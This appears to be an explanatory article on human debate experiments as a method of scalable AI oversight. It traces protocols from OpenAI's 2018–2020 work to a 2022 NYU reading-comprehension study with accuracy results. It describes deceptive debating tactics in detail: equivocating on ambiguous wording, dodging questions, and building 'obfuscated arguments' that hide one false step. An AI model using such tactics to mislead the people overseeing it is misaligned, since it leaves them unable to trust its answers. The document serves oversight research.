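# Human debate experiments for AI oversight: how the protocols were revised, from early null results to later gains

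## What human debate experiments test, and how

In a human debate experiment, two people who know the relevant material argue for opposing answers to a question. A third person, the judge, knows much less and decides which answer is correct. Researchers at OpenAI began staging such debates in 2018, and a group at New York University published larger and more controlled experiments starting in 2022. Both groups wanted to learn whether debate could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

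Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgement. People score or rank a system's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works as long as the people scoring can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, the same training produces systems that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A homeowner with one surveyor's report has a similar difficulty, because she cannot tell whether the surveyor left out the damp. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. One proposed answer is debate, in which two AI systems are each rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes, as if the homeowner had hired a second surveyor and rewarded each for finding errors in the other's report.

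### The 2018 proposal and its central assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game between two AI agents. Each agent receives the same question and states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each agent only for winning.

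"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about other considerations such as flight times or weather. If both agents are good at debating, each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so one short exchange is evidence of how the others would have gone.

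Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying agent loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training agents to win also trains them to be honest. Otherwise, the same training produces skilled deceivers. They treated the claim as something to test empirically, separately for each kind of question.

They did offer a theoretical reason for hope, from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that checks statements about a question q in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can solve the class of problems known as P. If one agent may give H a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is true",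 the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true", so the first agent wins only with a statement that survives every possible reply. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

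A debate about counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. They repeat this process on the half Bob picks until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that number, and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

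The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes on the small final check, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. They also listed ways human judges might fall short. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may lose track of a long exchange even if they could check every step in it. Some questions depend on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, and a debate that follows one line of argument may be a poor way to answer them. No proof settles whether people are good enough judges, so researchers have to run debates and count how often judges reach the right answer.

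### Why people stand in for the AI debaters

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, but Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should not wait for one. The eventual scheme has two AI debaters and a human judge, and they wanted to examine doubts about the judge. They therefore proposed using people as the debaters too, which makes the test a social science experiment that needs no machine learning.

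Irving and Askell guessed that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability and fails when they are below it. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust would get better answers from a debate than alone, while one who accepts anything that supports what they already believe would get worse answers, because the debaters would learn to tell them what they want to hear. Irving and Askell said that the threshold was an intuition and that they did not know which side of it people fall on.

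Irving and Askell wanted any such experiment to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. This is hard to test because the people assigned to lie must do it well. If they lie badly, out of reluctance or lack of practice, honesty wins and the experimenter learns little about a trained AI system that might lie fluently. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, in which experimenters approve a method that later fails.

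Irving and Askell also drew up nine requirements for a good debate task. The experimenter must know the true answer, yet the false one must look plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge. A full proof must be too long to fit inside the debate, since otherwise one side could write it out, but the judge must be able to check some facts. Nothing in a debater's tone or timing should give a liar away. There must be enough questions and people for the statistics to work. The last two requirements, which they held less strictly, were that tasks probe known biases and resemble real uses of AI. Several of the requirements make others harder to meet, and Irving and Askell doubted that one experiment could meet them all. They trusted relative results more than absolute ones. A finding that one form of debate beats another may carry over to future AI debaters even if a figure such as "90%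 accurate" does not.

Michael and colleagues still used human debaters in 2023, although language models could by then argue in fluent prose. They wanted the most skilled debaters they could get, as a proxy for AI systems stronger than those available at the time.

### The parts of a protocol

A protocol is the full set of rules for an experiment. An invented example shows what those rules must specify. In a story of about 5,000 words, Mara, the last engineer at a mining outpost, hears a rescue ship approaching and leaves the beacon off. The question is why. Answer A is that she is saving power for the heaters. Answer B, the correct one, is that she wants to keep the ship's crew away from an infection at the outpost. Answer A is wrong but plausible, because Mara spends the first three pages counting power cells in the cold.

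Experimenters must also set the expertise gap, the difference in knowledge between debaters and judge. Ideally the debaters would reason better than the judge, as a future AI system might. That is hard to arrange, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information instead. In their own informal trial, they hid a photograph from the judge. With Mara's story, both debaters read the whole text and the judge, Cora, does not. Protocols differ in how strictly they enforce this gap. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges 90 seconds with the passage, whereas Michael and colleagues never showed it to them. Either way, the gap is limited. Cora could understand everything in the story if she had an hour to read it, but there is no guarantee that she could understand the reasoning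 of a much more capable AI system.

A random draw then assigns answer B to Ana, making her the honest debater, and answer A to Ben, making him the dishonest one. In the 2018 game, agents instead choose their own answers and may agree. The experiment assigns answers because people who could choose would mostly tell the truth, leaving few lies for the judge to catch.

The number of rounds matters. In a one-round debate, each debater makes one statement. Ben quotes Mara counting her last eleven cells, and Ana quotes her burning the bedding from the sick bay. Cora then has two reasonable stories and little basis for choosing between them. In a second round, Ana can point out that Mara finds a full crate of cells in the hangar after the passage Ben quoted, and can quote the line about the crate. Ben then has to explain why a woman with a full crate is saving power. If lies are harder to defend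 than to attack, the difficulty should begin to show in this second round, which a one-round protocol leaves out.

Protocols also differ in what the judge may see and do. The judge needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fabricate. In the reading experiments, this is the snippet, a short verbatim quotation from the passage. Without snippets, the judge could not check conflicting claims about a passage that only the debaters can read. The rules may also let the judge question the debaters, decline to answer, give a probability instead of a verdict, or decide when the debate ends.

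The rest of the design depends on incentives. Ben needs a reason to lie well, so experimenters pay or rank debaters by how often, or how firmly, the judge sides with them. They also reward Cora for being right. Debates need a length limit or a penalty for length too, because in an endless debate Ana and Ben would eventually quote the entire story and eliminate the expertise gap.

The last part is the baseline, the condition that experimenters compare debate against. Both the baseline and the usual source of questions need a longer discussion.

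### QuALITY, the source of the questions

The New York University experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long texts. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 passages, most of them science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of public-domain books.

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole passage and wrote ten four-option questions about it. Two other groups then tested every question. In the speed test, five people read the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or keyword-search the passage and five more seconds to answer. In the untimed test, three or five people read the passage properly and answered. They also said whether the question had a single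 best answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was the most tempting. A question stayed in the dataset only if a majority agreed on the answer and a majority found the question clear, and 88% were kept.

The hard subset, QuALITY-HARD, consists of the 3,360 questions that most people in the speed test got wrong. Writers earned bonuses for producing them. In a sample, the majority answer from new readers with unlimited time still matched the official answer on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones.

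This suits debate well because the answer is known, skimming does not find it, and the most tempting wrong option gives the dishonest debater a position to defend. Debate experiments cut the four options to two. The weakness is that many questions seem to need only a small part of the passage. Readers rated only about a quarter of the hard questions as requiring a third of the passage or more, and they thought nearly a fifth needed only a sentence or two. *L-Eval*, a 2023 collection of long-text tests, reused 202 QuALITY questions and reports that extracting the right paragraphs is enough to solve most of them. On such questions, an honest debater who finds the right snippet has nearly won, so the debate tests whether evidence reaches the judge more than whether the judge can weigh arguments.

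### What "debate helps" is measured against

Suppose judges pick the correct answer in 80% of debates about stories like Mara's. Debate helped them only if they would have been right less often without it.

A judge who guesses between two options will be right 50% of the time, and a judge who cannot see the story does hardly better. Michael and colleagues asked judges for their odds before each debate, and in 91% of debates the answer was between 45% and 55%. Accuracy above this baseline shows only that the debate conveyed some information. A stricter baseline is the accuracy of a judge who has a minute or two alone with the text.

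A stricter baseline is a judge who sees the evidence without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues ran their single-round experiment in three versions: passage alone, passage with snippets, and passage with snippets and arguments. Comparing the last two isolates what the arguments add. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), kept only those two because the researchers already knew that snippets help. This baseline is slightly odd because the snippets come from the same writers who argued for the two answers. A judge who reads Ana's and Ben's quotations without their arguments still benefits from two opposed searches of the story. A null result here, meaning no reliable difference, therefore shows only that the arguments added nothing detectable to the snippets, and debaters might still help a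 judge who would otherwise have nothing.

In the remaining baseline, consultancy, the judge questions a single informed adviser, who defends the correct answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the adviser defends the wrong answer the other half of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer an "open" version in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

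Kenton and colleagues, who used AI models in every role, found that how well debate performed depended on what it was compared with. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks. Compared with a judge answering alone, it did better on tasks where the judge could not see the source text, and gave a small advantage or none on the others. It did worse than a judge who had the full text.

Strengthening the one-adviser baseline can shrink debate's measured advantage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports results for AI debaters on easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate and 73.5% with a single consultant, a gain of nine points. When judges instead read two consultants, one for each answer, who never replied to each other, they were right 82.2% of the time, almost as often as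 with debate. On the hard questions, debate led the paired consultants by 3.7 points, and that smaller figure is the better estimate of how much the debaters' replies to each other helped.

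## Informal and structured debates at OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI's first debates between people were about photographs of cats and dogs. In 2018 Irving and colleagues built a website on which two debaters saw a photograph and the judge saw a blank space. One debater argued that the animal was a cat, and the other argued that it was a dog. They could make any claim, true or false, and draw rectangles to show the judge which part of the picture they meant. Each could also reveal one pixel per debate, which the website guaranteed was genuine. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides at random.

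One pixel is very little evidence, but the threat of revealing it is the main constraint on a liar. Suppose Alice is honest and says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. If she were lying about a colour, Bob could reveal the pixel and win, so by not revealing it he concedes that she is right about the colour. Each new lie has to fit everything said so far. When Bob runs out of plausible lies, Alice reveals the pixel they disagree about.

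Staff at OpenAI played the game informally, and Irving and colleagues reported that the honest debater tended to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie is hard to construct. They did not say how many games were played, and they left formal experiments for later. The accuracy figures in their paper, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, come from a separate test on handwritten digits in which software played all three roles.

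The next debates used only words. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described a debate between two people who knew quantum computing. They argued about whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP, before a judge who had some background but none in that field. Irving expected the honest debater to be able to pin the liar down at every step. A debater who gives a false definition loses as soon as the opponent points to Wikipedia. One who claims that quantum computers can solve these problems efficiently has to invent an algorithm, since none is known. The honest debater then challenges its details until the dispute comes down to some algebra that the judge can check. In the debates that OpenAI ran later that year, honest debaters often failed to pin down dishonest ones.

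### Crowd judges and two baselines

Irving hired Elizabeth Barnes at OpenAI to work on the human experiments, as he later told Filan (2022) in the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. *Writeup*, a post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues about their work in the second half of 2019, describes an initial plan closely resembling an ordinary psychology experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words. Many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would then read the finished transcripts and choose an answer.

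The plan had two baselines. The easier one to beat was the judge's accuracy before seeing any information. The harder one was the judge's accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support either the correct or the incorrect answer. Comparing debate with this second baseline tests whether a debate helps the judge more than hearing one side. The baseline resembles a written form of consultancy in which the judge cannot ask the adviser questions.

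Barnes and colleagues stopped using the crowd workers early. The workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and screening them for ability did not fix this. The team also suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters, which they could not do by reading a finished transcript. They therefore switched to better judges who could take part in the debate.

The debates still did not work reliably, even with very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. This observation comes without numbers, but it suggested that hiring better judges would not be enough, so Barnes and colleagues began to look for the fault in the rules.

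### A target instead of a comparison

In theory, an honest debater has a systematic advantage because she can steer the debate towards the flaw in her opponent's argument. The team were not confident that this held in real debates, so they set a target to test it. Judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The experimenters and participants should also feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. The team dropped the statistical comparison with baselines.

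The team could quickly change a rule, hold a few debates and change it again, because finding a large shortfall in accuracy takes far fewer debates than measuring a small difference. Telling an accuracy of 70% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards takes roughly 350 judgements in each condition. Ten debates can be enough to show that accuracy under a set of rules falls well short of 90%. If the true rate were 90%, judges would get four or more wrong in only about one of every eighty sets of ten debates. The team worked mostly with people inside the project, because the rules still had many faults that were easy to find.

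In exchange, they gave up measuring how much debate helped. Rules that raised judges' accuracy from 55% to 80% would have counted as a failure, despite being a large improvement over the easier baseline. Without a control group, it was also hard to tell whether debates had improved because of a new rule or because the debaters had more practice. Largely the same people wrote the rules and decided whether they worked. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they did, which was more like "fiddling around".

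If debates worked reliably, the team planned to try harder to break them, with harder questions, more debates or a bounty for outsiders who could win dishonestly. If debates failed, the team would isolate the reason, state it precisely and design a rule against it. They aimed to end up with either rules that no one could break or a clearly described problem that no rule could fix.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, with limited quotations for the judge. The New York University group later used this format. The OpenAI team preferred physics because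 the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts.

Good questions were hard to find because attentive judges had to get them wrong, yet the experimenters had to understand them well enough to follow which claims in a debate were false. A question about slinkies (loose coiled springs) failed because the team could not easily find a compelling explanation of the spring's behavior, even though videos clearly show what it does. With other questions, the team noticed a reasonable case for a second answer only when they tried to write the dishonest argument.

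### Evasion, and debates about one claim at a time

Free-text debates failed because the dishonest debater could avoid the point. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked their own question. Other dishonest debaters ignored questions or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections had received a reply. Often, both debaters ended up repeating slightly different versions of their most persuasive point.

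A skilled liar could also control how the judge saw the problem by breaking it down in the wrong way, then making claims that were each true but led, within that framework, to the wrong answer. If the liar did this convincingly, the honest debater could only attack the liar's explanation, which seemed to work less well than giving their own.

A more careful judge might not have helped. Barnes asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists who each say that the other's argument has a flaw. However carefully she listens, the listener cannot tell which flaw to look into. The physicists do know, so the rules should use their knowledge to direct the debate.

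The team responded with a structured debate. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither gains from speaking first or last. Each supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters in total, then writes objections to the other's argument within the same limit. The other debater concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the sole subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. The team called this narrowing "recursion". It continues until neither debater challenges an objection or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides the dispute in the final round, and the winner of that round wins the debate.

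Barnes and colleagues also told the judge to assume that one of the two debaters was perfectly honest. If both accepted a claim, the judge could treat it as true, and a debater caught lying should lose. Spotting one lie is much easier than weighing two complete arguments. In real AI training both debaters might lie, but they argued that the instruction does no harm as long as complete honesty still beats every dishonest strategy. However, they worried that such a judge might give an AI system no credit for becoming slightly less dishonest, which could make honest strategies hard to learn.

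Somebody has to choose which objection to pursue. In 2019 the team let the dishonest debater choose, so that the tests would err on the side of difficulty. In a later version, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to make the choice. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, expose the flaw and win back the points, while a dishonest debater who keeps searching a sound argument loses points and finds nothing. The deduction also stopped dishonest debaters from repeatedly returning to the same question.

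### Ambiguity and the iceberg

Recursion made it harder for debaters to avoid the point, but it also separated each claim from its context, and dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous wording. Barnes and colleagues give an example using prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims there are five, partly because two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the supporting claim is true, but the total counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the claim is false because only 7 is left. The dishonest debater can wait to see how the opponent attacks before saying which meaning was intended.

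The physics debates had the same trouble, with words that were much harder to define. Ana is again the honest debater and Ben the dishonest one. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. Ben argues in two steps. He says first that the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and second that this increase makes the water spill over.

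No single meaning of "the iceberg" makes both steps of the argument true. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, because more ice ends up below the waterline. But that ice only fills space that the underwater part of the bubble used to occupy, so the water level doesn't change. If it means the ice together with the air inside it, an increase in displacement would raise the water level. But the displacement doesn't increase, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and the escaping air weighs almost nothing.

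Ben can still defend each step separately. If Ana denies that the displacement increases, he says he was talking about the ice alone. If she denies that the water spills over, he says he meant the whole iceberg. Only one of these disputes goes forward to the next round, so the judge never sees him give both answers. Ana can try to explain that the meaning of Ben's phrase has changed since the first round, but she has only 250 characters, and the explanation is hard to follow even with more. The team found that such explanations did not work reliably. They also couldn't tell judges to punish vague language, because an honest debater with so little space is vague too.

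The team's remedy was cross-examination. Barnes had first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but an opponent could always ask about something not on the list. She discussed the problem with Paul Christiano, who mentioned it to a colleague, Chelsea Voss. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that has not seen what happened later. This is easy with an AI debater, because a program can save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement.

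Ana can therefore question a copy of Ben from just after he wrote the sentence about the iceberg. She asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air below the waterline or only to the ice. The copy does not know which step she plans to attack.

If the copy usually answers "only the ice", Ana quotes this and attacks the second step, because more ice under water does not mean more total displacement. If it usually answers "the ice and the air", she attacks the first step, because the air escapes rather than sinking lower. If the answers vary, she asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. If the copy refuses to choose, she rephrases the question to address its objection, and if it still will not answer, she quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough but did not claim to know.

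In cross-examination, questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters long. A debater could ask about ten times and choose which answer to show, and the judge spent no time on an exchange unless someone quoted it. In the idealised mathematical model of debate, cross-examination raises the limit on what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. The team reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and worked through examples, but they did not publish a comparison of debates with and without it.

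### Two ways of copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes.

One method relies on backtracking. Ana and Ben tell each other as much as they can about what they mean. If Ben then answers a cross-examination question in a way Ana did not expect, the debate returns to the round she asked about. Ben confirms his answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Ana free to attack a different step. Once a debate runs to the end without another surprise, Ana could predict every answer she wanted to use, so the effect is the same as if Ben had committed to those answers at the start. The method depends on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back forever.

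The other substitute uses teams of two. Ana's and Ben's partners leave the room before the debate begins. As Ana and Ben argue, they also write notes about what they mean, which both of them can see but the judge cannot. If Ana suspects that Ben has changed his meaning to suit the moment, she issues a challenge. Ben's partner comes back, reads the debate and the notes only as far as the disputed statement, and answers the same question Ben did. Ana's partner then reads everything, including both answers, and guesses which one came from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ana's team wins the whole debate. If Ben has shifted his meaning, his answer should look different from his partner's, because his partner hasn't seen the later rounds. If Ben has been consistent, the two answers should be hard to tell apart.

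The team had not tested this version when they described it, and a reader soon found a flaw. If the two answers are indistinguishable, the guess has only an even chance of being right, so a dishonest team with a less than even chance of persuading the judge should always issue a challenge. By the end of 2020 the rules no longer included the guess. Instead, the partner, who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, answers the cross-examination questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

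### More rules in 2020, and the return of crowd judges

*Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, lists several further faults and the rules they wrote to address them. For example, a dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack, and none was false. The new rules added a question to every round about which answer the round's claims supported, and the honest debater could choose to debate that question instead.

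For answers given as probabilities, Barnes and Christiano proposed scoring debaters on accuracy, with large penalties for confident mistakes, and training them to get the highest expected score instead of the most wins. They wanted to avoid rewarding exaggeration. If the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whichever figure turned out closer will favour the liar 98% of the time.

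Some of the fixes were to the experiment itself. Debaters were wasting effort on the meaning of physics problems, so the team appointed a "question-definer", who answered questions about the wording without seeing the debate or knowing the solution. The question-definer was supposed to know no more physics than the judge.

The team also brought back crowd workers as judges. Workers from Positly, a service that recruits people for online studies, had previously judged poorly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly, so the team wrote a short screening test. To qualify, a worker had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement preserved the expertise gap, because someone who found the easy problems trivial might not need the debate.

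In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception". They would play the dishonest role against honest debaters the team had trained, and judges recruited through Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to decide the final round. The honest role required more time, ideally at least five hours a week for at least two months. Barnes wanted to start with a small pilot because she expected to find flaws in the experiment that were unrelated to debate. If the rules held up, she would bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. This was close to the test that Irving and Askell had asked for in 2019. The December post does not include the number of debates each side won.

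### Obfuscated arguments

The December post reports a problem that the team could not fix, called the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, though neither can point to the faulty step. Recursion and cross-examination are of little use against it because they mainly help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is.

Barnes had run into an early case in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, leaving friction aside, both would squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe should squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly certain that this was wrong but could not say why. She could still make the perpetual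 motion argument, and a judge might well have found it more convincing. But the judge would then have been comparing two whole arguments, which debate is supposed to avoid.

The 2018 debate about counting primes fails in the same way if the debaters are imperfect. Barnes and colleagues imagined debaters who can count exactly in short ranges but usually have to estimate in long ones. Suppose Ana and Ben both happen to know the true total for one long range. Ben claims eight more and spreads the excess evenly, so his count for each half is about four too high. Ana knows his total is false, but her estimates are too rough to show which half to attack. Either choice leaves half of the excess behind. After three steps, about one false prime remains in the part they are discussing, and every further step halves the chance that it is still there. By the time the range is short enough to count, Ben's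 figure for it is probably correct, in which case he wins.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe, which is easiest to see in formal logic. Ben has to defend a false statement F. He picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true under the rules of logic. So exactly one assertion is false, and nobody knows which. If Ana challenges either one, Ben supports it in the same way, using a new statement that has an even chance of being true. Supporting both this way gives four assertions, each with a one in four chance of being the only false one. If he could repeat this until there were ten levels, he would have 1,024 assertions, one of them false. A debate follows only one path through this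 tree of assertions, so Ana would have one chance in 1,024 of ending up at the false one.

In a physics debate, Ben cannot rely on pure logic, so he looks for claims that an honest debater might make. Each claim should probably be true if his answer is right, have about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong, and be something he can build on. After he has made enough of these claims, he is either defending something true or has collected so many useful falsehoods that he can support almost anything.

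A judge cannot reliably recognise such arguments by their length, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial trees for honest answers to their physics problems. Each tree had around 30 statements with less than half of it filled in, and a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a single statement to side with the honest debater. Ben can also make the same complaint about Ana's sound argument, saying that it must contain a mistake but that he cannot tell where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other does not, and nearly every step anyone checks turns out to be fine.

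Ana may have good reasons for her suspicion. A physicist knows from experience that reasoning about energy tends to be cleaner than reasoning about forces, and that an argument like Ben's looks suspect. But this knowledge comes from solving many problems, and she cannot explain it step by step to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may only be able to verify arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. In the mathematical analogy, the limit drops from NEXP to a much more modest class called MA, which roughly covers questions whose whole argument a debater could write out for the judge to check. They believed that many important decisions are not supported by arguments of that kind.

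The evidence for this problem is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Barnes and Christiano said that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. A few months later Barnes was more guarded, telling Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this. The team had written some of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a person could get good at writing them with practice. When a reader of the December post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The tactic was less obviously useful in free-text debates, because dishonest debaters have easier ways to cause confusion there.

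Neither post gives an accuracy figure, a win rate or a number of debates for human participants. The 90% was a target, and nobody reported how close the debates came to it. OpenAI therefore published a record of failure modes, written by the people who ran the debates, rather than a controlled null result. The team never reported a comparison between judges with and without a debate, so even the debates they considered failures may have left judges better informed than they would have been alone.

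Barnes and Christiano turned to finding ways to trust what a model has learned from data without making it argue every point. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be more useful for this than further work with people. Irving stayed with debate but changed his mind about keeping the judge silent, as the 2018 proposal had done. In 2022 he told Filan that this was obviously a mistake, because people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood.

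## One round of written arguments, 2022: no gain in accuracy

In April 2022, Parrish and colleagues published a study comparing how often judges were right with and without the debaters' arguments. The OpenAI team had dropped this kind of comparison. Parrish's team also cut debate down to a single written round and did not let the judge ask questions.

The researchers eventually wanted to collect paired arguments for training language models to argue for competing answers and cite evidence for each. Skilled people wrote the arguments for this first test, which ruled out poor AI writing as an explanation for any failure.

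### How the writers built their cases

The questions came from a draft of QuALITY. For each question, Parrish and colleagues kept the correct option and one wrong option that people had already found tempting. A wrong option qualified if at least three of the five readers in Pang and colleagues' speed test had chosen it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole passage had named it the most tempting wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues discarded any question with no such option.

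Fourteen experienced freelance writers then read the passages and argued for one option per question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long (about 85 words) and came with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. The writers cited the snippets by number.

About half of the options each writer defended were wrong. Nobody told the writers which ones, although someone who had read the story could usually work it out. Writers earned a bonus for every trial judge they persuaded, and a larger one if the answer was wrong, because a convincing case for a wrong answer is harder to write. Between rounds, they could look up how many judges had sided with each argument. They did not see the opposing writer's arguments.

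In one published example, the question is what "clearly showed a sense humbleness" [sic] in Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct option is that he didn't realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar. The wrong option is his "quaint behavior" at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

The writer defending the correct option argued that Si looks up to the Kudos Room as a place for the elite and used to dream about it alone in his spacecraft. When a woman called Natalie recognises him there, he is taken aback and plays down his fame. In one snippet, he is "disconcerted" when she notices his space pin.

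The other writer argued that people in Si's profession expected a high standard of living and valued symbols of prestige such as gold watches, while Si wanted only enough money to live on. In the snippets, Si chooses to retire on a small income instead of flying two or three more trips, and he wishes for "something a bit more tangible" than a watch.

Each case has a weak point visible in its own snippets. In the case for the wrong option, Si's wish for something more useful than a gold watch could be practical or ungrateful as easily as humble, and no snippet describes how he behaved at the banquet. In the case for the right option, Si's reply is "gratified" when Natalie marvels at meeting the famous Seymour Pond, which doesn't sound especially humble. In a longer debate, each writer could have attacked the other's weak point, but here the judge had to notice both without help in a minute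 and a half.

### Ninety seconds, three conditions

The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. A worker could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a timer. For the next 90 seconds they could see the entire passage, which takes about twenty minutes to read. Then everything except the question and options disappeared, and the worker had 30 seconds to choose. The researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

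The conditions differed only in what appeared alongside the passage:

- **P (passage):** the judge saw the passage alone, and could skim it or search it for keywords.
- **PS (passage and snippets):** the judge also saw the snippets for both options. Clicking on a snippet scrolled the passage to that place and highlighted it.
- **PSA (passage, snippets and arguments):** the judge saw all of this and the two written arguments.

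Three workers judged each question in each condition. Over three rounds, workers rotated through the conditions in a random, balanced order, and no one judged the same question in more than one condition. A difference between conditions was therefore unlikely to come from one having better judges or easier questions. Workers found out immediately whether they were right, and most of their pay depended on being right.

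OpenAI's team had found crowd workers inattentive, but most judges in this experiment were making an effort. About one task in ten was a disguised attention check. In the conditions with snippets, the researchers took a snippet or argument from a different question and attached it to the wrong option, so anyone who looked would see that it didn't belong. With the passage alone, they used questions that a quick search could answer. Among workers who had done at least five checks in a condition, the median score was 88.9%, and only 6.2% of workers did badly enough to lose access to the task. However, spotting an argument from a different question is much easier than weighing two relevant arguments.

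### Snippets helped, and arguments did not

Judges were most accurate with the passage and snippets, and least accurate with the passage alone. Adding the arguments to the snippets did not improve their accuracy. The order was the same whether Parrish and colleagues counted the questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two did.

They presented this main result as a chart, without an overall percentage for each condition. They did publish percentages for three groups of questions, sorted by which readers had found the wrong option tempting in the earlier QuALITY tests:

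| Who had found the wrong option tempting | P | PS | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

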